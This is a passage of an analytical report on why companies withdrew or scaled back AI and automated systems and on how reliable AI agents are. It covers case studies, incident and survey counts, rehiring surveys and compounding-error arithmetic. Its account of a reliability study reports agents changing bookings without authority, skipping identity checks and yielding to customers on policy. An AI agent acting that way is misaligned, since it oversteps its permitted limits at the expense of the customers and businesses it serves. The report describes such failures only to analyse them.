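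Klarna also had a commercial reason to spend more on people. The $40 million was about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue, so bad service could cancel it out by driving away relatively few customers. Siemiatkowski told The Star that investors would not cheer a $2 million saving on software, because they wanted growth. He also promised customers that they could always reach a human if they wanted one. To keep that promise, Klarna has to pay for enough staff to serve anyone who asks for a person, including customers whose questions the assistant could have answered.

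### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It attributed 45 of them to a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Staff, however, told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the union's *WIN*. The union said the bank would not be open about its call volumes and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

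The bank reversed the 45 cuts the following month. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed. The Market Online reported that the bank also apologised, said the roles "were not redundant" and began reviewing its internal processes. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

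The Market Online reports the rise in calls as a fact, but Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* attributes the claim to the union. Bloomberg's wording is safer, because the bank's admission that it made a mistake about the jobs does not confirm the union's numbers. The union had an obvious interest in the outcome, but so did the bank, which backed down once the dispute reached a tribunal.

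The bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls and the staff's claim that volumes were rising may both have been accurate. Suppose the line received 50,000 calls a week, then demand grew by 3,000 and the bot dealt with 2,000. Staff would be answering 51,000 calls a week, which is 1,000 more than before but 2,000 fewer than without the bot. The number of calls staff answer is the relevant figure for deciding how many people to employ.

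Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it is hard to see how it justified cutting 45 jobs. Divided among 45 people, that is one call each every 51 minutes of a 38-hour week. If a call takes ten minutes and staff spend 70% of their paid time on calls, 2,000 calls are a week's work for about 13 people. To replace 45 people, the bot would have to take about 7,200 such calls a week. If it took mainly short calls of four minutes, 2,000 of them would amount to only five jobs. The gap is large, although the bank may have had other grounds for the number, or some of the jobs may have been part-time.

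The overtime suggests the bank was short of staff, but it is weaker evidence that the number of calls rose, because longer calls would also have caused overtime. The bank had expected staff to handle harder calls. A spokesman defended the bot to Cyber Daily by saying that automating simple queries let staff focus on complex ones "that need empathy and experience". Those calls presumably take longer, which was a reason to expect the bot to save fewer jobs. Call times from before and after the launch would show how much this mattered, but neither side's public account of the dispute includes them.

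The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of disguising job cuts as innovation and told Cyber Daily that the bank was also moving work to India. If the bank wanted to cut the jobs anyway, the case is weaker evidence about how companies estimate savings from AI. But the bank abandoned its estimate when it had to defend it before a tribunal.

The bank's admission doesn't show how well the bot worked. It may have answered every simple question correctly and still not have freed 45 people. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union treated the outcome as a win on jobs and expected the bank to keep replacing people with machines.

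### Ford's experienced engineers

Commonwealth Bank could correct its mistake within weeks because most of the affected employees had not yet left. Ford took much longer. In June 2026 it said it had spent three years bringing in 350 experienced specialists to fix quality problems that its automated systems could not solve, according to Quartz (2026). The 350 include new hires and promoted employees as well as rehired staff, as The Next Web (2026) explains, although headlines described them as rehired.

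Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had wrongly believed it could bring in AI and still get a high-quality product. Experienced engineers had left before anyone transferred what they knew to the automated tools, which then amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws. A tool that checks a new part against written requirements, for instance, will pass a bad design if the only person who knew about the flaw never wrote it down. Poon was vague about why the engineers had left, so it isn't clear that Ford had replaced them with AI.

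Ford's tools didn't work properly without the experienced engineers' knowledge, which is a different problem from the one in the call centres, where software took the easy requests and left people with the hard ones. Part of the engineers' time therefore counts as upkeep, m, in the saving per task, and a company that treats their departure as a saving is cutting the maintenance of its own system.

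Ford kept the tools, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the specialists work alongside newer employees, combining their experience with AI and teaching them to prevent problems. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, reports no indication that Ford's AI systems had caused harm in its assessment of one of the news articles it collects, and describes the systems as part of a successful effort to improve quality. The entry's title nevertheless attributes recalls to AI failures.

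That effort seems to have worked. In 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's ranking of initial quality, for the first time in 16 years. Ford kept using the AI when it added the engineers, so the ranking can't show how much each contributed.

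## How the causes compare across the cases and in larger counts

Ford, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank kept their AI but changed their minds about how many people they needed, whereas in most of the earlier cases the company removed the machine. The table compares the main cases. Time in use runs until the company decided to stop or change course.

| Case | Time in use | First visible failure | Who noticed | Causes, main one first | What survived |
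|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henn na Hotel, Sasebo | About 3½ years | Bedside robots failed at simple questions and woke guests | Guests and staff | Brittleness; customer rejection, hidden human workload, maintenance cost | Robots at reception, and a growing hotel chain |
| Walmart's shelf scanners | About 3 years | None in public | Managers | A cheaper human alternative; possibly customer rejection | Similar robots at Kroger and other chains |
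| Amazon's cashierless supermarkets | Under 4 years | Late receipts and no running total | Shoppers, then a journalist | Customer rejection and maintenance cost; hidden human workload, change of strategy | The same system in stadiums, hospitals and colleges |
| Cruise's robotaxis | Under 2 years | Cars stalled in traffic | Residents and city officials | Harm and regulatory action, then continuing losses; brittleness | Some technology, in GM's driver assistance |
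| McDonald's voice ordering with IBM | Up to 3 years | Wrong items in orders | Customers, who filmed it | Probably brittleness; customer rejection | Voice ordering from another supplier |
| Starbucks' stock counting | About 8 months from the announcement | The app confused similar milks | Café staff | Brittleness; hidden human workload, more frequent deliveries | A chatbot for baristas and other AI tools |
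| Klarna's assistant | About 15 months | Lower quality of service | The chief executive, in public | Too much weight on cost; harder requests left for people | The assistant, with more work |
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | About a month from job cuts to reversal | Overtime, and team leaders answering phones | Staff and their union | An overestimate of the staff it could replace | The bot and the 45 jobs |

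### What recurs, and the exceptions

Brittleness is the most common main cause. Ordinary things caused failures in the hotel's bedside robots (a snore), IBM's software (a second lane of cars) and the Starbucks app (two similar cartons). Walmart is the clearest exception, because it dropped robots that seem to have worked about as well as it wanted.

The people who dealt with a system usually noticed problems before its owner admitted them. Starbucks baristas saw wrong counts while the company reported how often its shops counted. Bank staff worked overtime while the bank reported that its bot had reduced calls. Both companies tracked a number that could look good while the work went badly. Klarna was an exception, because its chief executive announced that quality had declined while the company's published satisfaction figures showed no decline.

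Hidden human workload contributed to several withdrawals but is hard to establish as the main cause of any. Amazon, for example, had enough other reasons to remove cashierless checkout from its supermarkets. Hidden labour also doesn't always lead to withdrawal. People entered every order at most of the restaurants that used Presto's drive-through ordering, yet the voice product survived the company's collapse. A restaurant has little reason to give up a service because of hidden labour if the supplier pays for that labour.

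Cruise is the only case in the table where an injury and a regulator started the withdrawal. The withdrawals at Cruise and Starbucks were the most complete, since Cruise never restored its paid driverless service and Starbucks went back to counting by hand. In the other cases, the same system or another doing similar work continued.

The companies in the table are all well known, and journalists wrote about every one of them. The table therefore leaves out cases that get no press coverage, such as a small restaurant chain returning a leased robot. Researchers have collected larger sets of abandoned systems, and in some of these sets harm is a far more important cause than it is in the table.

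### Incident records and practitioners' accounts

Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of harms and controversies involving AI, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that describes the owner's response. They found 143 entries and dropped 52 after reading them. In each of the remaining 91, an organisation had abandoned an AI system, and in 77 of them (85%) it did so after deployment.

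They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. The last column below leaves out those five. A cell gives two figures where the paper's text and its summary table disagree.

| Factor | 91 incident cases | 17 survey cases | 12 survey cases that ended in abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 3 |
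| Feedback or protest from people affected | 48 or 45 | 8 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 or 23 | 14 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Resource limits | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The causes differed sharply between the incident cases and the survey cases. Ethical concerns, often about discrimination or privacy, were a factor in 89% of the incident cases and 18% of the survey cases. Resource limits were a factor in 4% of the incident cases and 53% of the survey cases.

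The survey is tiny, but the contrast looks much the same without the five systems that nobody abandoned. A bigger problem is that only one of the 12 abandoned systems, a chatbot for public assistance applications, had reached deployment. The survey therefore mostly covers projects that ended before they did any real work, and a system that nobody has used can't have discriminated against anyone. Some of the contrast would exist even if both records were complete.

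Even the incident cases involve more than ethics. Development problems appeared in more than a quarter of them, according to the paper's text, and nearly all of those involved poor performance in a trial or in use. A system that wrongly accuses people of fraud is both inaccurate and unjust, so a reader of the database could reasonably classify it as either a performance problem or an ethical one.

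### Governments that changed course

Public bodies have to explain their decisions more often than companies do, so their withdrawals are a useful check. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 cases in which an automated decision system was paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. More than half involved policing or the law.

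Doubts about whether the system did what its designers intended were a factor in 31 of the 61 cases. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26 of the systems, journalists had investigated 24, and legal action was a factor in 19. Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias was a factor in only 13.

Public bodies had put 31 of the systems into use before stopping them. This group differs from the 31 systems whose effectiveness was in doubt. Of the systems in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, where there may have been no working system to withdraw. Excluding these cases, 31 of 43 systems (72%) ended after they had gone into use.

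Redden and colleagues had no separate category for cost, so their count can't show how often money was the reason. It does show that performance can be a common reason in a public record. Government agencies commission audits and reviews, and some act on the results. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited an outside review of a predictive policing system during a trial and then decided not to adopt the system. But Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

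In all these counts, a typical system had more than one cause. The average number of causes per system was 2.4 for the government cases, 2.2 for the incident cases and 2.6 for the practitioners' cases. These averages depend on how finely the researchers divided the causes, but it is still unwise to attribute a withdrawal only to the reason the company announced.

### How a campaign ends a system

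Johnson and colleagues traced 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. By the time of the study, owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the rest. The study is unusually informative because it allows a comparison between withdrawn systems and those still in use, which most collections of withdrawn systems do not.

The campaigns tended to pass through six stages, though not always in order. People discover that an algorithm exists or does harm. Critics then gather evidence, which Johnson and colleagues call diagnosis, and spread it. They enter a dialogue with the system's owner, sometimes in court, which leads to a decision to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. The final stage, called death, covers winding the system down and any attempt to compensate the people it harmed.

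Publicity often determined whether an owner withdrew a system. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a child-welfare screening tool for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. Two weeks later, the department decided to halt the pilot. Courts could force an uncooperative owner to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case.

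Consumer products were also withdrawn sooner than systems that officials used to make decisions about other people. People know when they are using a chatbot and can post its mistakes online, while a family may never learn that an algorithm has scored them. Stand-alone products were also easier to remove. When a court barred an algorithm that assessed who should receive care, officials had to quickly find another way to do the assessments.

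Cruise fits this account well, and Starbucks fits parts of it. Baristas discovered the miscounts and Reuters reported them, although Starbucks gave other reasons when it retired the app four months later. Walmart does not fit. Nobody campaigned against its shelf scanners, and outsiders could see only two of the stages, the decision and the end. The six stages describe how critics get rid of a harmful system, but a company that is losing money on a system can skip most of them.

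### The selection effect

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some kinds of case are more likely to enter a record than others. An invented example shows how strong it can be. Suppose organisations withdraw 1,000 systems, 100 because of harm and 900 because of cost or poor performance. Journalists and campaigners get 60% of the harmful cases into a public database but only 1% of the others. The database then contains 60 harmful cases and nine others, so harm accounts for

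60 ÷ (60 + 9) = 87%

of the recorded withdrawals, although it caused 10% of the real ones. Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns in 89% of their incident cases. Their figure is therefore compatible with a world in which harm is a rare reason for withdrawal, and equally with one in which it is common. To tell which is right, someone would need to know how many quiet withdrawals the database misses.

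Almost any list of AI incidents would include Cruise, but probably not Walmart's robots, because they hurt nobody. The Henn na Hotel has an entry in another incident database even though its robots did little more harm than waking people up, which suggests that funny incidents can be recorded as well as serious ones.

Surveys of practitioners are skewed in the other direction. The people who build a system know when its budget ran out or its data proved useless, and they can report this even if the press never covered it. But builders may not hear from the people the system affected, and some may find it easier to report a lack of money than an ethical failure. Chappidi and Singh recruited their respondents through professional networks, and even these volunteers were more willing to discuss projects that had continued than ones that had stopped.

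An owner's stated reason does not settle why a system was withdrawn, either. Critics objected to misinformation from Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh. Both concerns may have been real, but a researcher would record the case as ethical or financial depending on whether they read only the criticism or only the statement.

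Records of withdrawals also leave out the systems that are hardest to remove. If stand-alone chatbots are withdrawn quickly and software embedded in a benefits office stays for years, a list of abandoned systems will overrepresent chatbots. Their frequency on the list would be weak evidence that they work worse than the benefits software.

### Abandoned systems that come back

Many withdrawals are temporary or local. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that the owner had reinstated or kept running elsewhere. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. The hiring software company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening product but continued to sell the rest. Applied strictly, this rule would probably exclude Amazon's cashierless checkout, which the company removed from supermarkets but kept in stadiums.

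Johnson and colleagues did the reverse and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had given it up. Their best example is PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned and Redden and colleagues list it as cancelled, although it never left the market.

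The results of a count also depend on when it is made. When McDonald's dropped IBM in 2024, it appeared to have abandoned voice ordering. By late 2026 it was planning a national rollout for the following year, so the decision looked more like a change of supplier with a two-year gap.

Practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey often expected their abandoned projects to resume if they had more time, staff with more capacity, or a closer partnership with front-line organisations. Others had found it cheaper or easier to buy a similar tool, so their organisations may still have automated the task after the project ended.

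### What Sinch counted as a rollback

Recent surveys of AI agents report much higher rates of withdrawal. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) found that 74% of organisations with a live customer communications agent had shut one down or rolled it back. The rate was 81% among those that described their safeguards as fully mature.

The European edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* adds that the January 2026 survey included only directors, vice-presidents and top executives. It covered 2,527 of them in ten countries. Since 62% had an agent in use, the 74% is presumably a share of about 1,570 respondents.

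The survey counted organisations, not agents. According to TechRadar, a company qualified if it had pulled at least one agent on governance grounds. Suppose each agent has a one-in-eight chance of being rolled back, independently of the others. A company with ten agents then has a

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

chance of having rolled back at least one. So a headline that seems to describe the failure of most agents could describe an industry in which seven out of eight have stayed in service. Sinch does not publish the number of agents per company, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

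Many of the rollbacks may have been temporary suspensions rather than withdrawals. Sinch's own account describes support queues that return to normal when the agent comes back online. The published findings do not separate permanent stops from temporary ones, such as switching an agent off for an afternoon after a data leak.

The survey also can't show whether governance failures cause more withdrawals than cost does. Respondents blamed exposure of customers' personal data (31%), made-up answers (22%) or the lack of a usable audit trail (16%), and 4% gave another reason. These shares add up to about 74%, so each respondent seems to have chosen one reason from a list of governance failures. High running costs and customers who preferred a person do not appear on the list, except perhaps under "other".

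Sinch explains the 81% by saying that companies with better monitoring notice failures that others miss. This is plausible, and Starbucks' experience shows that a company can miss errors at its own branches. But Sinch also reports that European companies with the most mature governance are the furthest along in deployment, so they may have more agents. In the invented example, going from 10 agents to 12 raises the chance of at least one rollback from 74% to 80% without any change in monitoring. Some companies may also have built strong safeguards because an agent had already gone wrong.

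Technical leaders reported a rollback rate of 77% and business leaders 69%. That eight-point gap is similar to the seven-point gap between mature companies and the average. Countries differed more. In France 90% of respondents reported a rollback, while in Britain 38% reported none.

Sinch, which sells cloud communications services, argues that better communications infrastructure is the remedy (Carey, 2026, *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*). Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. Searching that many pairs will usually turn up some strong relationships. More importantly, Sinch found that more confident companies did not have fewer rollbacks, so the correlation is little evidence that better infrastructure would prevent them.

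In a less-noticed part of the survey, Sinch reports that 84% of engineering teams working on these agents spend at least half their time on safeguards, and that teams with live agents spend more time on them than teams still preparing to launch. If so, the upkeep of an agent (m in the saving per task) does not shrink after launch. Sinch has an interest in this claim too, because it wants to sell those teams a platform that does some of the work.

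Another survey found a much lower rate. *AI Rollback* (2026), an article from the Indian news agency ANI, reports that 18% of organisations surveyed by CambrianEdge.ai had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives because of poor quality or weak adoption. The two surveys measured different things. Sinch's 74% applies only to companies with a live agent, or about 46% of everyone it asked. CambrianEdge.ai asked about AI initiatives in general, and giving up an initiative is a bigger step than withdrawing one agent. The company blames the rollbacks on weak collaboration between staff and AI, and 62% of its respondents had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work.

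### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. News reports have often presented this forecast as a measured figure.

Gartner's announcement mentions a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI. Of those polled, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly and 42% conservatively. Gartner did not publish a calculation showing how it got the 40% figure from these answers or anything else.

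The forecast also mostly covers projects that had not reached real work. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma described most agentic projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept, and it is normal to cancel a trial when it shows that an idea isn't worth the money. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI offered genuine agents, so some of the cancelled "agents" may turn out to be relabelled chatbots.

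Gartner Japan was still presenting the original forecast more than a year later, at an event in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The forecast's deadline is a year away, and nobody has published a count of cancelled projects that could confirm or refute it.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discovered only after an incident. Unlike the other 40% prediction, this one counts enterprises instead of projects and concerns agents in real use. It also includes demotion, which presumably means that an agent stays in service with a higher review rate. For example, an agent that used to issue refunds on its own would have to ask a person first.

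Gartner gave no method for this prediction either. Sinch's survey found that 46% of respondents had already rolled back agents four months before Gartner predicted 40% for demotions and decommissionings. Probably either the two firms mean different things by these terms, or the companies Sinch surveyed are unusually keen users of agents.

In a third forecast, upkeep matters more. *Gartner*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that Gartner expects that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will give up agentic systems that a vendor's engineers built for them. The expected reasons are rapidly rising costs and companies' inability to develop the systems further once the contract ends. Ford had similar trouble after its experienced engineers left, although the knowledge it lost was its own.

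Gartner sells research and advice to companies, and its 2025 announcement directs clients to a report on how to avoid failure with agents. A warning that many projects will fail is good publicity for such a report, though the forecasts may still be right. RCR Wireless' *Gartner* used Klarna to illustrate the 2025 forecast, although Klarna never cancelled its assistant and later gave it more work.

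Some independent evidence supports the part about cost. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, mostly on agents, and then kept the tools but capped what each employee could spend, according to TechSpot. Its chief operating officer acknowledged that it was hard to link the spending to measurable improvements. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found that Adobe, Salesforce and two other companies also preferred to narrow their use of agents, and were learning that agents are worthwhile in fewer, more targeted uses.

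### Surveys of rehiring

Several surveys ask whether companies have rehired after cutting jobs because of AI, which they can do without giving up the software.

Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 33% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles, and 36% for more than half. These figures cover only companies that had made layoffs, not all companies that use AI.

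In the report's results, 31% of organisations said that rehiring had cost more than they had saved, while 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead. These results do not support the heading above them, which is that 75% of organisations found that the layoffs cost more than they saved. The exact percentages also don't fit a base of 600 people. They match 236 answers (73, 100 and 63), or twice that number, so Careerminds probably put the question only to companies that had rehired. The results would then leave out companies whose cuts had worked well enough that they never needed to rehire.

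Respondents most often explained disappointing results by saying that the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected (55%). This fits the hidden workload in several of the cases. Careerminds sells workforce-planning software and outplacement services, which help laid-off employees find new jobs. Its report recommends redeploying staff and ends by promoting the software. The report also cites Klarna as a company that rehired for the roles it had cut, although Klarna had bought most of its customer service from outside suppliers.

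The recruitment firm Robert Half found less rehiring. TechSpot reports that about 29% of the companies in its survey had rehired for exactly the same roles they had eliminated. Of the 2,000 hiring managers surveyed, 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports a separate Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, in which 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had since restored the same or very similar positions. Robert Half calls these "AI correction hires". The firm benefits when companies hire, so it has as much reason to publicise rehiring as Careerminds has to publicise badly planned layoffs.

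The forecasts on rehiring also use different units. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under other job titles. Forrester, another research firm, predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs. If every such company rehired for one in ten of the jobs it had cut, Gartner's forecast would come true but Forrester's would be far too high. Forrester also expected much of the work to go to cheaper staff abroad, so the people laid off would not necessarily get their jobs back.

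Gartner analyst Kathy Ross added that broader economic conditions, not just automation, had influenced most of the recent cuts. A company that blamed AI for layoffs it would have made anyway may rehire when business improves, and that rehiring would not be evidence of how well the AI worked. Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders found that only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. If half of those companies rehire, as forecast, about one in ten customer service departments will have cut staff because of AI and then rehired.

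## Which failures are likely to recur in AI agents

Surveys of rollbacks and rehiring count companies' decisions but contain little information about how the agents went wrong. A hotel robot and a refund agent have almost nothing in common as machines, so the older withdrawals are useful evidence about agents only where the same mechanism operates in both. That has to be checked separately for each cause of withdrawal.

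### How errors compound

Brittleness can do more harm in an agent than in a bedside robot, because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. When Churi, the bedside robot at the Henn na Hotel, misheard one question, the mistake didn't affect the next. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record early in a refund, every later step is wrong too, even if the agent carries it out well.

Suppose each step goes right with probability p, errors are independent and nobody repairs them. A task of k steps then succeeds with probability pᵏ. For 20 steps,

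0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 82% of its tasks correctly, and one that gets 95% right completes about 36%. The chance of success drops below half at 69 steps for the first agent and at 14 for the second.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and a real agent can do better, partly because errors cluster. Suppose the agent still gets 95% of steps right on average, but 99% on four-fifths of its tasks and 79% on the rest, which are unusually hard. It then completes about 66% of its tasks, because many of the errors fall in tasks that an earlier error had already spoiled.

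An agent can repair its own mistakes. If it notices and fixes four out of five, an error rate of 5% per step effectively falls to 1%, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. But it can only fix the mistakes it detects. When a connection times out, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but it may not notice that it refunded the wrong person, because the confirmation is the same as for a correct refund.

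Checks along the way help with mistakes of that kind. Suppose the agent that gets 95% of steps right has a 20-step task and a checker that catches every error. If the checker looks only at the end and the agent starts again after any error, a correct result takes 2.8 attempts on average, or 56 steps. If the checker looks after every five steps and the agent repeats only the failed block, the average falls to 26 steps, but the number of checks rises from 2.8 to 5.2. When the checker is a person, checking only at the end may well be cheaper, even though the agent does twice the work. Checking afterwards doesn't help once the agent has done something it can't undo, so checks are most valuable just before actions such as payments or deletions.

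Companies have mostly limited agents to short sequences of steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilot use. About 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

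The study covers only agents that were running, so it can't show that agents with longer chains failed more often. It also predates the models companies use now, and some companies have probably lengthened the chains since.

### What repeated tests found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent agents are and whether they are brittle. The study ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

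Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data the agents received.

One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The measure is severe, since four successes out of five earn only 0.36, but it helps an owner decide how much of the agent's work needs checking. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of requests, the owner can send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. If it fails at a random tenth, its average success rate is the same, but somebody has to check all its work.

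Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem, so its attempts differ more.

In the brittleness results, most of the agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data but had more trouble with changes in wording, the reverse of what the older cases would suggest. Broken tools and rearranged data are the software equivalents of the rain and blocked corridors that the hotel's porters could not handle. An agent that deals with the public will often meet changes in wording, since a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Some models were much more sensitive to such changes than others, and the latest ones were modestly better.

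Agents also have to recognise which of their work is doubtful if the owner wants to review only part of it. The researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But an agent that gets 80% of tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help the owner find the failures. Recent models were better at distinguishing their failures from their successes on the customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

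Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The evidence for low consistency is good, but their overall score probably understates the progress. The score includes resistance to tool faults and format changes, where most models already had little room to improve. It leaves out rule-breaking, which the researchers report separately because averaging could obscure rare but disastrous failures. The newest models did markedly better on rule-breaking. They less often changed bookings without authority, skipped identity checks or let a customer talk them out of a policy. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

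### Maintenance without worn parts

An AI agent needs maintenance because the things it depends on change, rather than because parts such as wheels or microphones need replacing. For example, the supplier may release a new model, another company may change the interface the agent uses to look up parcels, or the agent's owner may rewrite the refund policy.

Of these, a change of model seems to cause the most trouble. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their instructions, connecting code and tests around how a particular model behaved. A newer model could break the agent even if it was better in general, so some teams kept an old model running alongside the new one. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, without further training. Teams that train a model further may have to repeat the training when the supplier replaces that model.

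This cost is easy to leave out of a budget. Suppose a company keeps 500 test requests, runs each five times whenever the model changes, and has people check every result at 80 cents each, the same review cost as in the first example of the saving per task. Each model change then costs $2,000. With four changes a year, testing alone costs 20 cents a request for an agent that handles 40,000 requests a year, as much as all the upkeep in that example. For an agent that handles 400,000, it costs two cents a request.

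Many companies could not run such a test. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in use. Their users may therefore be the first to notice that an update has made the agent worse, as baristas were with the miscounts at Starbucks.

Interface changes may require less maintenance for AI agents than they did for older software. The agents that coped with renamed fields and reordered data in the reliability tests would not have needed a repair. But an agent can't infer a new refund policy from the data, so it will keep applying the old one until someone changes its instructions.

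### When people accept an agent

Most of the evidence on acceptance is indirect. Of the deployed agents Pan and colleagues surveyed, 52% mainly served employees and 40% mainly served outside customers. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes did less harm there and experts could catch them. Customer rejection therefore looks rarer than it might be if the same agents faced the public.

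Speed mattered less for these agents than it did for Rita, the robot waiter at Chili's. Two-thirds of respondents could tolerate a response time of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, where they could prepare an insurance request, for example, without keeping a customer waiting at a table. Teams reported that an agent taking several minutes could still be ten times faster than a person. Teams whose agents talked to people aloud had a much harder time, because even short pauses disrupt a conversation.

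People also seem to tolerate mistakes they can reject before the mistakes have any effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers read the suggestions before accepting them. They note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer service agent whose answers are final.

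Reading an agent's suggestions takes work. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking. Hidden human workload can return through this checking. A company that employs reviewers knows what they cost, but if it tells its staff to check the agent's work before using it, the time is counted as part of their ordinary jobs. Shoppers at a self-checkout also do work that the company doesn't record, but the company pays for its employees' time whether or not it records how they spend it.

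### Why the older failures may not apply

A serious objection to drawing lessons from any of this history is that the withdrawn machines were built for narrow tasks. Churi could not tell guests when the theme park opened, but a current language model with access to the park's website could, in several languages. The deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey covered 26 fields of work, and many used the same few models. An agent's failure in one job is therefore poor evidence about the next job, which was not true of a robot built to carry luggage.

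The machines also improved slowly, if at all, while models now improve within months. Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 82%, and a rate of 99.9% raises it to 98%. A company could therefore be right to withdraw the first version of an agent, but that version's failure would be poor evidence of how the third would perform. McDonald's, for example, returned to voice ordering after dropping IBM's system.

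Agents are also cheaper to repair and to abandon. A supplier can correct a fault in every copy at once, though one fault can also stop every copy, as it did at Cruise. A company doesn't have to install ceiling cameras or put a robot in each bedroom, so it can try an agent on one team's work, stop after a week and lose little. A high rate of withdrawal might therefore mean only that companies are experimenting more.

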